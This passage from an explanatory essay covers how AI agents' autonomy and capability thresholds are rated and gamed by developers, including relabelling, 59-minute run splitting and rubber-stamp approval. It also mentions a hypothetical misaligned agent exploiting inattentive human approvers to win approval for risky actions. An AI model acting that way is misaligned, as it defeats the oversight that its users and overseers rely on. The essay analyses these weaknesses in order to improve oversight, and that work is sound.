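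This threshold again concerns capability, on the condition that the model gets little human help. The wording doesn't specify how much help is too much. A model that needs one hint during an attack would be nearly as dangerous as one that needs none, much like Feng and colleagues' two money-making agents. The wording may also change, since OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

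The consequences of crossing a threshold can also change. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's older policy specified safeguards for each capability level and included a commitment to pause. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated research, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have an outside expert review its risk reports, among other measures. It recommends that developers also make a strong argument that their models won't enable or cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to meet this standard if competitors don't.

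### Changing the rating without changing the machine

Once a rating has consequences, people have reasons to change it without changing the machine. A carmaker may want buyers to think that a car drives itself, while telling the authorities that the driver is in control. The Automated Vehicles Act addresses such marketing claims by letting the government reserve certain words for authorised vehicles. A business that uses a reserved word to sell any other vehicle commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison.

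Developers of AI agents may seek a lower rating, for example by describing an agent as "decision support" because a person signs off on its output. This would achieve little under the EU definition, since a system that only makes recommendations already meets it. Such a low threshold is crude, but it is hard to avoid by relabelling a system. A certificate that capped autonomy at level 4 would be much easier to get around, because a developer could add an approval button to an agent designed for level 5.

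A person who must approve each of an agent's actions may stop checking them. Suppose an employee receives 600 requests from an agent in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 48 seconds for each, and gets into the habit of approving them all. The agent is formally under close supervision because a person approves every action, but by Newman's criterion it is operating autonomously, since the person who could intervene isn't really watching. Feng and colleagues also worry that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, could exploit this inattention and gradually persuade the user to approve risky actions.

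An auditor could test an approver by slipping in requests that nobody should approve. If the approver blocks two out of 20, the approval step stops about 10% of dangerous requests. The share of bad requests that people stop is better evidence of oversight than the fact that an approval step exists. A high approval rate alone is little evidence of poor oversight, because a good agent may make hardly any bad requests.

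The British rules for user-in-charge cars don't require the user to watch the road while the car drives itself, only to respond to requests to take over. A request must be noticeable and leave enough time to respond, and a user who ignores it can become liable for what happens next. A software company could similarly ask its employees to review a few consequential actions properly instead of approving hundreds of trivial ones.

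Teams can also get around numerical limits. If a company required approval for any run longer than an hour, a team could have its agent stop after 59 minutes and start again. The agent would do the same work with no more supervision than before.

Thresholds that a company applies to its own models create a more subtle incentive to underestimate them, because crossing a threshold can be expensive. Even monitoring requires extra computing, about 20% for OpenAI's new system by Constantin's estimate. Evaluators can also underestimate a model without meaning to. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as keeping the best of several attempts, though it thought a serious underestimate was unlikely. Since April 2026, a trust with a role in Anthropic's governance has had the power to approve the company's choice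 of outside reviewers. This makes it harder for the company to pick a lenient reviewer, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the models could replace Anthropic's researchers.
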